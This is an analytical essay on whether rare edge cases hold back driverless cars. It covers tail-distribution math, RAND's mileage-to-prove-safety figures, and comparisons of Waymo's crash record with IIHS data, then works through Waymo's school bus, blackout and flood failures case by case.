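| Rank to the power −1.5 | 54 percent | 1,000 times as much |
| Rank to the power −2 | 68 percent | 100 times as much |
| Each kind half as common as the one before | 90 percent | 10 times as much |

The unseen share falls even faster when the number of kinds is fixed and all of them are fairly common. With 1,000 equally common kinds, it is about 37 percent after 1,000 events and 0.005 percent after 10,000.

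So the common argument holds for some roads but not others. If β is near 1.25, the tail is heavy, and driving in search of new situations is a hopeless way to gain another nine of reliability. If the tail is thin, a large fleet will find the remaining situations in a few years. To see which case is closer, a developer could calculate f₁/n for the first tenth of its log and again for the whole log. A fall from 3 percent to 1.9 percent would indicate a heavy tail, and a fall from 3 percent to 0.3 percent would indicate a thin one.

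No operator appears to have published how often its cars meet each kind of situation. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) comes closest. It fits a heavy-tailed curve to the behavior of human-driven and automated vehicles in datasets from several continents, and finds that the curve matches extreme behavior better than a bell curve does. For human drivers, the fit explained 97 percent of the variation on average and 74 percent in the worst case. Because the curve describes how much vehicles' movements vary, it may show that violent braking is more common than a bell curve predicts, but it doesn't show how many kinds of situation there are.

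Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide. He now writes that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, which is plausible, since ordinary things can combine in so many ways. But any row of the table could still be true if there were infinitely many kinds of edge case. The important factor is how quickly those kinds become rare, and no public data establishes that rate.

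### Learning a situation after meeting it

A car may also need to meet a situation many times before handling it well. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that this makes a heavy tail even worse for systems that learn to drive by imitating people. This difficulty arises because ordinary driving has more than one right answer, whereas Liu and Feng's curse of rarity comes from how seldom danger appears in the data.

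Suppose a car could pass an obstacle on either side. The training data shows a driver going left one day and right the next, and each example pushes the network's settings a little in a different direction. These pushes cancel out on average but leave random drift. After T training examples, a rare situation with probability p has supplied about p × T useful pushes, while the drift has grown to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

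p × T ÷ √(T/d) = p × √(T × d)

The network learns the situation reliably only when this ratio is large enough, which takes at least about 1/(d × p²) examples. A situation that is ten times rarer thus needs a hundred times as much data. With a power-law tail, the share of driving that the network gets wrong then falls no faster than

error ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β))

This exponent is half the one for the unseen share. When β is 1.25, it is −0.1, so ten times as much data cuts the error by only about 21 percent. Cutting the error to a hundredth would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

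The proof uses a very simple model in which a network with one hidden layer learns from one example at a time. Nine out of ten examples are of a single common type, whose correct answer is random, with even odds. The rest are rare examples, each with one correct answer, and their frequencies follow a power law. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that the large networks in real cars would do even worse, but they don't prove it. They point out that their value of 1.25 produces an exponent close to the ones they cite for language models, but the value doesn't come from driving data.

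The model's most important assumption is that the answers to the rare examples can be completely arbitrary, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. In driving, the answers are often related, and a car that has learned to go around a mattress has learned most of what it needs to go around a sofa. Because the model assumes that generalization is impossible, it can't show that generalization fails in practice.

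The result also assumes that the developer trains on situations at their natural frequency. If a situation occurs once in a million examples and the developer raises that to once in a thousand, the network needs only a millionth as many examples to learn it. Simulation is good at making a rare situation more frequent once somebody knows it exists, so the theorem is a reason to use more simulation, at least for known problems.

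Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua draw a similar conclusion, and Mobileye stands to gain from it. They write that end-to-end learning can still work but that just collecting more data brings diminishing returns, and they refer readers to Meteor as the way around the problem. In *Driving The Long Tail*, they call the tail "enumerable" with the right tools. That is hard to reconcile with a tail so heavy that cutting the unseen share tenfold takes 100,000 times as much driving. Meteor can identify the failures that appear in Mobileye's recordings, but this doesn't show how many failures have yet to be recorded.

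### What a larger fleet changes

Fleet size affects how often the public sees strange failures and how quickly the developer learns of them. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in a fleet to turn another batch of quirks into regular problems. A company with 10 cars can be satisfied if they get down the street without hitting anything. With 100, the cars start to encounter wet concrete, towed vehicles and utility poles in the middle of the street. With 1,000, they often encounter messy situations that a person could muddle through but a robotaxi can't.

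If Waymo's fleet went from driving 4 million miles a week to 6 million, it would meet a once-in-10-million-mile event about every 12 days on average, instead of every 17 or 18.

A fleet can have more incidents per week without its cars getting worse. Suppose β is 1.25, and both the weekly mileage and the total mileage grow tenfold. The chance that an event is new falls by 37 percent, but the fleet meets about 6.3 times as many new kinds of situation each week. News reports of odd failures would increase even though each car was becoming more experienced. If each kind were instead half as common as the one before, the number of new kinds per week would stay about the same.

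Koopman's main example is a Waymo car that was carrying a passenger and couldn't handle a road closure caused by a grass fire near San Francisco. A police officer had to get in and move it. Koopman points out that the safety standard UL 4600 has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020. The situation was therefore foreseeable, but the failure still shows that a growing fleet will expose gaps in testing or in the car's abilities.

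### Why unseen does not mean failed

The unseen share measures how often a car meets something new, and says nothing about what the car does next. Pal and colleagues separate the two with a formula for accuracy, which works equally well for failures:

failure rate = (1 − U) × F(seen) + U × F(unseen)

U is the unseen share, and each F is the share of events of that type in which the car fails. If U is 3 percent and the car fails in 2 percent of new situations, then 0.06 percent of all events are failures in new situations. At one event per 100 miles, that is about one such failure every 167,000 miles.

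A developer can reduce U by driving more, or reduce F(unseen) by building a car that copes better with novelty. Halving either one brings the same benefit, but with β at 1.25, halving U takes 32 times as much driving. Even a modest improvement in the car's general competence may therefore help more than a very large number of extra miles.

The product U × F(unseen) corresponds to the "unknown unsafe" situations in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design can't cope with the situation. The standard sorts situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are safe. The developer is supposed to find the unknown unsafe ones and reduce the risk until what remains is acceptable.

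Koopman thinks searching for unknown situations works well for driver assistance, where a system that helps in nine emergencies out of ten is still a benefit. A driverless car must be far more reliable, and he doubts that a search can find enough of the unknown situations to make it so. Some search methods also depend on what experts already suspect. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes earlier work in which experts drew a network of conditions and the sensor problems they might cause, then used data to estimate the probabilities. If the experts left out a condition, estimating the probabilities would not add it to the network.

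A log also gives a rough estimate of the unknown unsafe share. If the car failed in 6 of the 300 kinds that appear once, the estimate is 6/10,000, or 0.06 percent. But a car that drives past a stopped school bus without detecting anything unusual may not log an event at all, so the estimate can miss the failures in which the car was most confidently wrong.

Waymo is trying to lower F(unseen) in two ways. It uses a vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret scenes far outside the car's usual training, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash. The model is too slow to control the car, so its output serves as hints for a faster system. A separate safety program checks every path the car proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can block a dangerous one. Koopman recommended a similar division in his 2018 talk, with a complicated "doer"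 that drives and a simpler "checker" responsible for safety. A checker can prevent a collision with an unidentified object, but it is less likely to help if the sensors register wet concrete as ordinary road, because the path then looks legal.

When the car can't work out what to do, it can stop or ask a person. This is why *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* calls for cars that can detect a surprise as well as handle one. Koopman considers detection a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A remote assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene. Stopping is usually safer than guessing, but it can cause harm in a freeway lane or in front of a fire engine.

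Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars fail in situations that are new to them, so the best public evidence is indirect. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo estimates that they had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Over that distance, the cars must have met a great many new situations, and very few of those can have ended in a serious crash. The crash figures don't measure how many ended with a car stuck in the road.

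## Counting the road miles needed to show safety

Driving on public roads exposes new situations and also builds a crash record. A developer could ignore the share of situations still unseen and drive until the record shows that its cars crash less than people do. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles that would take in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time.

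### Where 275 million miles comes from

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of a deadly crash in every mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is (1−F)^n. If that chance is only 5 percent and the car still completes n miles without a death, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below F. Setting (1−F)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1−F) ≈ 3/F

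In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

Even a clean record over that distance shows only that the car is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes more driving. If H is the human rate and A is the fraction by which the car improves on it, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

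n ≈ (6.2/H) × (1−A)/A²

The 6.2 reflects 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The required distance, n, is 11 billion miles for a car that is 20 percent better and 215 billion for one that is 5 percent better, because a smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
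|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Car's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20 percent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Large improvements take far fewer miles to show. If self-driving cars had a death rate 80 percent lower than that of human drivers, about 580 million miles of driving would give a better than 80 percent chance of showing that they were safer. This figure comes from an exact calculation, because RAND's approximation is unreliable when there are only a few deaths.

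### What software updates and new cities do to the count

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which requires the same software and the same driving conditions throughout. Strictly speaking, a developer should restart the count after every software update.

Waymo mostly pools its driverless miles across all software versions. It argues that most of the miles are recent, that splitting the data would make the results less certain, and that studies of automatic emergency braking also pooled versions. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on safety, but it can hide a regression, a fault that an update introduces into behavior that worked before. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for 24 million miles, the pooled reduction in those crashes would fall only from 82 to 81 percent. Looking at those miles separately would reveal about 32 injury crashes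 instead of 16.

New cities cause a similar problem. Waymo reports a 100 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, so a fleet that was no safer would still have none about one time in seven. The cities in Waymo's data through 2025 also had no appreciable snowfall, so the data don't measure how safely its cars drive in snow.

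The death rate for human driving also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicles improved.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. The newest total is from late October, when Sina Auto's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026) reported that the chief executive of Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, had put it above 300 million. The fleet was adding about 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, so the total was probably closer to 340 million by late October. If the fleet was driving 5 to 6 million miles a week by November, it would take about a year at that rate to cover RAND's 275 million miles and around 40 years to cover 11 billion.

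Waymo compares its cars' crashes, taken from the reports that NHTSA requires, with human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same areas. It leaves freeways out of the human data and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were also 82 percent less frequent. These differences are far too large to be luck. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. The improvement was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 where human drivers would have had 169, presumably because a car can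 do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's latest figures show no sign that safety stopped improving as the fleet grew. Subtracting its March totals from its June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, down from 0.71 through March. The drop could be chance, and Waymo may still revise some of the reports.

The record also seems sufficient to show a reduction in serious injuries. Waymo's percentages imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. The count excludes crashes for which Waymo had not yet obtained a police report.

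Waymo said its data through 2025 covered too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths. RAND's threshold of 275 million miles is based on deaths on all US roads. A closer benchmark comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. In its data for Waymo's cities, excluding freeways, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, with each vehicle in a crash counted separately. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The difference from six would be statistically significant only if no more than one of Waymo's three serious crashes was fatal, and Waymo's comparison does not separate fatal crashes from other serious ones.

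### The insurance institute's study

IIHS published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. The researchers dealt with the difference in reporting rules by reading the description of every crash. They started with 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies, and removed about a quarter because the car was not on a public road, was not driving itself or had not really crashed. For each of the rest, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. If no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159 of the remaining 736 incidents.

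Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is a reduction of 68 percent, with a margin of error from 60 to 75 percent. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the same figures. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* puts the reduction at roughly 65 percent and dates it to last year, but neither detail matches the study.

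In the study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 percent higher, but that figure was based on two crashes. The study was also too small to show much about cyclists. Waymo's cars were in crashes with three cyclists, slightly more than expected at the human rate. In Waymo's much larger record, the rate of injury crashes with cyclists was 86 percent lower than the human rate.

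The IIHS study is valuable because it is independent, but the researchers depended on the companies' own descriptions, some heavily redacted. They also had to leave Waymo's competitors out of the crash rate calculations because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Objections to the benchmarks

Critics can reasonably object that Waymo chose its own benchmark. The choice matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human drivers' rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS puts it at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably because IIHS included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also have affected the IIHS result for the city.

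A harsh test is to compare every injury crash in Waymo's record with IIHS's lower human rates, which have no adjustment for unreported crashes.

| City | Waymo, through June 2026 | Humans, according to Waymo | Humans, according to IIHS, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

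*Injury crashes per million miles, excluding freeways.*

Even in this comparison, Waymo's rate is about 47 to 63 percent lower, depending on the city. There is little doubt that Waymo has an advantage, though its size is uncertain.

Empty cars are another complication because they have nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Because airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

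The average human driver may also be too low a standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues say that crashing less often than humans does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo defends the comparison as a measure of its effect on today's roads. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with people driving recent models, a tougher benchmark. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than those drivers.

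Some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete (Hawkins, 2026), and analysts have pointed to limits in it, such as that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo publishes the identification number of each crash report it uses, so outsiders can check what it counted. But it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car. This makes the comparison fairer, because police data omit such vehicles too, though it also excludes some harm that a badly placed robotaxi can cause.

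### Reading the serious crashes one by one

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car onto a freeway it was not equipped to use, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain, and nothing touched the Waymo.

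The newsletter examined 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, someone hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, someone ran into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and responsibility was mixed or unclear in the remaining four.

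In one of those four, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 to 6 miles an hour. Most of Waymo's other likely mistakes involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. In Arizona, for example, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which then ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

Most of these descriptions come from Waymo, which has an interest in how the crashes are described. Still, IIHS reached a similar conclusion about 64 earlier crashes, judging that Waymo's car was or may have been the main contributor in 10. Few of the serious crashes seem to have involved unusual road conditions, and most began with another driver's ordinary mistake.

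### How a good average can hide a bad tail

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Waymo's driverless freeway service. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* quotes the agency as saying the service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering restricted areas. The comparison of Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers excludes freeways, and its latest data end in June, so the suspension does not contradict that record.

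The two could be consistent even if freeways were included. Suppose Waymo's cars entered a closed work zone once every 5 million miles, and one in 50 of those entries seriously injured someone. That would add 0.004 serious crashes per million miles to Waymo's current 0.011, and the total would still be 93 percent below the human benchmark. But in a fleet driving 5 million miles a week, a car would enter a closed work zone every week, and road workers would face most of the added risk.

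An average also counts only the mistakes that end in a crash. If 49 of every 50 cars that enter a work zone come out without hitting anyone, the crash record barely reflects the problem. If a regulator already knows about the fault, waiting for the average to get worse means waiting for people to be hurt.

### Musk's 10 billion miles

In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving requires roughly 10 billion miles of training data. He attributed this to the long tail but gave no calculation. His number is close to RAND's 8.8 and 11 billion miles, but RAND calculated how many miles are needed to compare death rates, not how many are needed to train a system.

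Crash evidence has to come from miles the system itself drives without supervision, on real roads rather than in simulation, using software close to the version the company wants to release. Every uneventful mile counts, because the crash rate is crashes divided by miles. Training data can also come from human drivers, supervised cars or simulation, and a developer can discard most of the uneventful miles.

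Ten billion supervised miles would not prove that a car is safe without supervision, since a person may have prevented crashes. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the 10 million miles Tesla announced on December 2 may include supervised driving. If they were all driverless, they would be enough for a useful comparison of injury crashes, provided Tesla also published details of its crashes. Understanding AI found that Tesla redacts almost all of the important information.

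The shape of the tail determines whether 10 billion miles is a sensible training target. That distance is about 33 times Waymo's 300 million miles. With the heaviest tail compared earlier, that much more driving would only halve the unseen share, while with a thin tail it would be far more than a developer needs. Waymo was running driverless taxis long before it had 300 million miles, so service within limited operating conditions can't require 10 billion. Musk wants cars that can drive everywhere, which may well take more data, but he has published nothing to show that it takes 10 billion miles.

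### Staged release

Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Waymo's launches work in a similar way. First, a trained specialist rides in the car while it drives itself. Then the car carries only employees, with nobody at the wheel. Next, Waymo invites people from an interest list, and finally it opens the service to everyone. Freeways follow a separate sequence, with driverless testing as the last step before public rides. A new vehicle also starts near the beginning, as Waymo's Hyundai Ioniq 5 did in July 2026.

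Deploying cars in stages limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do while the developer gathers evidence. By the rule of 3/F, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show that the injury-crash rate is below Waymo's human benchmark. A hundred cars, each driving 190 miles a day, roughly Waymo's average, would cover that distance in six weeks. Showing the same for serious-injury crashes would take 14 million miles, or about two years with the same cars.

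Waymo doesn't wait that long. It opened its Dallas and Houston services to people on its interest list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. To assess the risk of serious injuries, it has to rely partly on its record in other cities, again assuming that conditions are similar. The early stages also miss most rare situations. In 800,000 miles, a fleet has only about an 8 percent chance of encountering a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles, so many first encounters will happen after the public starts riding.

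Those six months are one measure of the time staging adds, and they exclude the earlier tests and the later work on freeways. Testing can also injure people. Engadget cites a TechCrunch report that Waymo's and Zoox's cars injured dozens of test drivers last year, often by braking suddenly.

Not all of this delay is evidence that rare conditions slow deployment. Even a car with no faults would have to go through the stages, because its developer would not yet know it was free of faults.

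## Sorting the failures of driverless service by cause

If rare, unforeseen conditions hold driverless cars back, they should cause many of the failures of cars already in service. Waymo's cars failed publicly in several ways between September 2025 and November 2026. Some failures involved conditions that developers could have tested but perhaps had not, or had tested and not solved. Others had little to do with unusual road conditions. A software update can break behavior that worked before, and problems outside the car can disrupt the service, such as remote agents falling behind.

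### School buses and the August 2025 update

A stopped school bus is one of the most foreseeable road conditions. All 50 states require drivers to stop for one with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In the fall of 2025, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were driving past such buses more often than before.

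Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect notice for the 3,067 affected driving systems. The fault arose in four steps.

1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for the bus.
2. A separate feature keeps the car from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include school buses.
3. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do.
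4. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

The feature in step 2 was older than the August release, and neither the buses nor the roads had changed. Waymo says the bad behavior appeared only with that release, which makes it a regression.

A simulator could have exposed this fault if the test ran long enough. A car that stops correctly and moves off 20 seconds later would pass a 15-second test like those in nuPlan. The scene would also need to include whatever led the system to calculate that it was in the way, such as a bus at a certain angle or a second vehicle behind. Waymo's notice includes no simulation results from before the release, so outsiders can't tell whether the company ran such a test and got the wrong answer or never ran it.

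The failure was rare per mile, even though cars often meet stopped school buses. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week that October, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The true failure rate was higher, because some passes went uncited and much of the fleet was in other cities. Still, someone who knew only the rate might have guessed that the cars were failing in a rare situation. Failures per stopped bus would be a better measure. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had met, and for any simulations of the problem.

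### Why the November fix did not end the violations

Waymo's first known case was on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then continued. Engineers traced the cause in October. On October 30 a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by November 17, 56 days after the first known failure. Waymo decided on December 2, two weeks after the rollout was complete, to call the fix a recall.

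The Austin school district reported five more violations in November, after Waymo had told it that an update was in place. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) presents these as evidence against the fix, but they are weak evidence because the rollout took 12 days and some cars may still have had the old software. It is harder to attribute the later violations to old software, since Austin had counted 20 violations by December 1 and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

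On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. It did so because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after November 17, 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true, and together they give a rough idea of how much the fix helped.

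This estimate assumes that the later incidents all happened between November 17 and early March, a period of about 15 weeks. Waymo's weekly mileage doubled from two million to four million over roughly that time, so the fleet would have driven about 45 million miles, compared with about 18 million in the nine weeks before the fix was complete. If more incidents happened in the later period than in the earlier one, the rate per mile fell by less than 60 percent. The estimate ignores school holidays and any incidents after March that brought no citation, but it suggests that the first repair was partial and a later one worked much better.

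The fix was partial, at least in that cars were passing buses for more than one reason. The September 2025 incident in Atlanta that first brought in federal investigators does not fit Waymo's account of the regression very well. The car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, stopped, drove around the front near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* that the lights and stop sign were not visible from where the car approached. A simulator can show a bus from any side, so this too could have been tested in simulation. The car had other clues, since the bus had extended a crossing arm at the front and children were walking past it.

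A third cause was human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, on a dry road in daylight. An empty Waymo car stopped first for the bus, and three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After another car went by, the agent answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, followed by one more car. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people.

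In that case, the car responded correctly at first and sent the right question to a remote agent. To find the fault, Waymo would have had to test its remote agents, for instance by showing them recorded scenes and counting their wrong answers. It could also have changed the rule so that a single "No" from a remote agent could not override what the car's sensors had detected.

"Passing a school bus" covers at least three kinds of failure, if two events count as the same kind when one fix would solve both. The November update targeted one of them, although Waymo says it also included other improvements around buses.

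### What the school buses cost Waymo

Waymo lost very little service over the school buses. On November 20, 2025, Austin's school district demanded that it keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours a day. Waymo refused, saying the updated cars already did better than human drivers around school buses.

Human drivers do set a low standard. Cameras on Austin's 519 school buses catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. At that rate, Waymo's 24 violations in about five months were under 1 percent of the total. Whether that is a good record depends on Waymo's share of the traffic around school buses, which nobody has published and which could easily be far below 1 percent.

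The district's police also objected that tickets had no effect. Assistant chief Travis Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because it compares thousands of separate drivers with one piece of software installed in thousands of cars, but the difference is real. A ticket changes one driver's behavior within days, while a fleet repeats the same mistake until engineers find the cause, and then every car changes at once.

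In December, Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot and tested them for four hours around seven buses from different manufacturers. Two or three more violations followed. The test is the part of this case most favorable to premise 4, that developers can find the remaining faults only on real roads, because Waymo apparently wanted recordings of real buses. But it got them in an afternoon in a parking lot, and it already knew which fault it was looking for. If the citations did stop in March, the whole repair took about half a year, and Waymo can have spent very little of that time waiting for an unusual event.

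### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure left traffic signals dark across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stood still at intersections. Waymo later reported the 1,593 stoppages to the state.

The driver's manual covers dark traffic signals, which drivers must treat as four-way stops. Waymo said in a blog post a few days after the blackout that its cars follow this rule and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars also sometimes sent requests to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service. During the blackout, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for a response.

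Suppose 800 cars share ten agents, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so the agents can handle 1,200 requests an hour. Normally each car sends one request every two hours, for a total of 400 an hour, and hardly any car waits. If the traffic signals fail and each car sends a request every half hour of driving, requests initially arrive at 1,600 an hour and a queue builds up. It stops growing when about 200 cars are stopped and waiting, because the 600 still driving send only 1,200 requests an hour. Each car in the queue waits about ten minutes.

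Simulating one car in the same blackout, with an agent who answers in 30 seconds, would not reveal the fault. The car would pause at the dark signal, get its answer and cross, even if the test were repeated a million times. The fault occurs only when many cars need help from the same few people, so a test has to include the fleet, the agents and the queue between them. It doesn't need realistic images. Once somebody had asked what would happen if every signal in the city went dark, they could have predicted the backlog with a spreadsheet.

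The real event was worse than a simple queue because stopped cars slow the traffic around them and can lead other cars to ask for help. Waymo's figures are still consistent with its explanation. Nearly all the stoppages ended with the car driving itself away, as expected if most of the cars could handle the intersection and were waiting for permission.

A citywide blackout is rare, so it counts as an edge case under the definition used to test premise 3. But people had imagined this kind of event, and the cars were capable of driving through it. Koopman, Kane and Black had warned in 2019 about events that affect many cars at once, and the industry had seen a smaller example when ten cars stalled in San Francisco in 2023. The failure led Waymo to suspend service in the city until the next day, and the public lost a good deal of patience. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about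 power failures so that they would cross dark signals with less checking.

Fleet growth made this failure more likely. A rule that every car should request help when in doubt causes little trouble in a fleet of 50, but it can block traffic across a city when the fleet reaches 1,000. This supports Koopman's view that each tenfold increase in a fleet brings new problems, though here the new problem was the size of the fleet itself.

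Robotaxis also stopped in Wuhan, China, in 2026. As with the San Francisco blackout, the question is whether the cars stopped for a shared reason. If a server, data link or software release fails, every car that depends on it can stop on an ordinary street, and more practice in simulated traffic would not help. Unlike the cars in Wuhan, San Francisco's stopped during a visible power failure, so people who make the common argument that road conditions are to blame could at least cite an unusual one.

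### Floodwater in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio during extreme weather. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Nobody was hurt.

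Floods are easy to foresee, and Waymo had certainly thought of them. Ten weeks earlier, it had published a simulated flood to demonstrate its World Model. But that scene was set in a cul-de-sac, and the recall concerns faster roads, where a car has to decide from farther away and risks being hit from behind if it stops in the lane. The demonstration shows that Waymo could generate a scene of a flooded street, but not whether anyone had tested the driving software on a flooded 40-mile-an-hour road or what the result would have been.

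The car's perception worked at least in part, since it recognized the water and slowed down. The mistake came afterward, and Waymo's notice does not give the cause. The car might have misjudged the depth, which is hard to tell from the surface of muddy water, or its rules might have allowed it to drive slowly through anything it was unsure about. An error in judging depth would be hard to test for in a simulator, because the simulated cameras and lidar would have to reproduce the look of deep water accurately. A flaw in the rules would be easy to test for in almost any simulator.

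Unlike the school bus fault, the flooding fault was probably old, since the recall covers software going back to March 17, 2022. By the end of March 2026, the fleet had driven about 220 million miles without a human driver, so the cars had either seldom encountered deep water on a fast road or been lucky when they did. Much of that driving was in Arizona and California, and floods that are rare in Phoenix may be common in Texas in spring.

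The flood had a clearer effect on service than the school buses did. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads had an elevated risk of flooding. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 systems. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated May 11, lists the permanent remedy as still under development.

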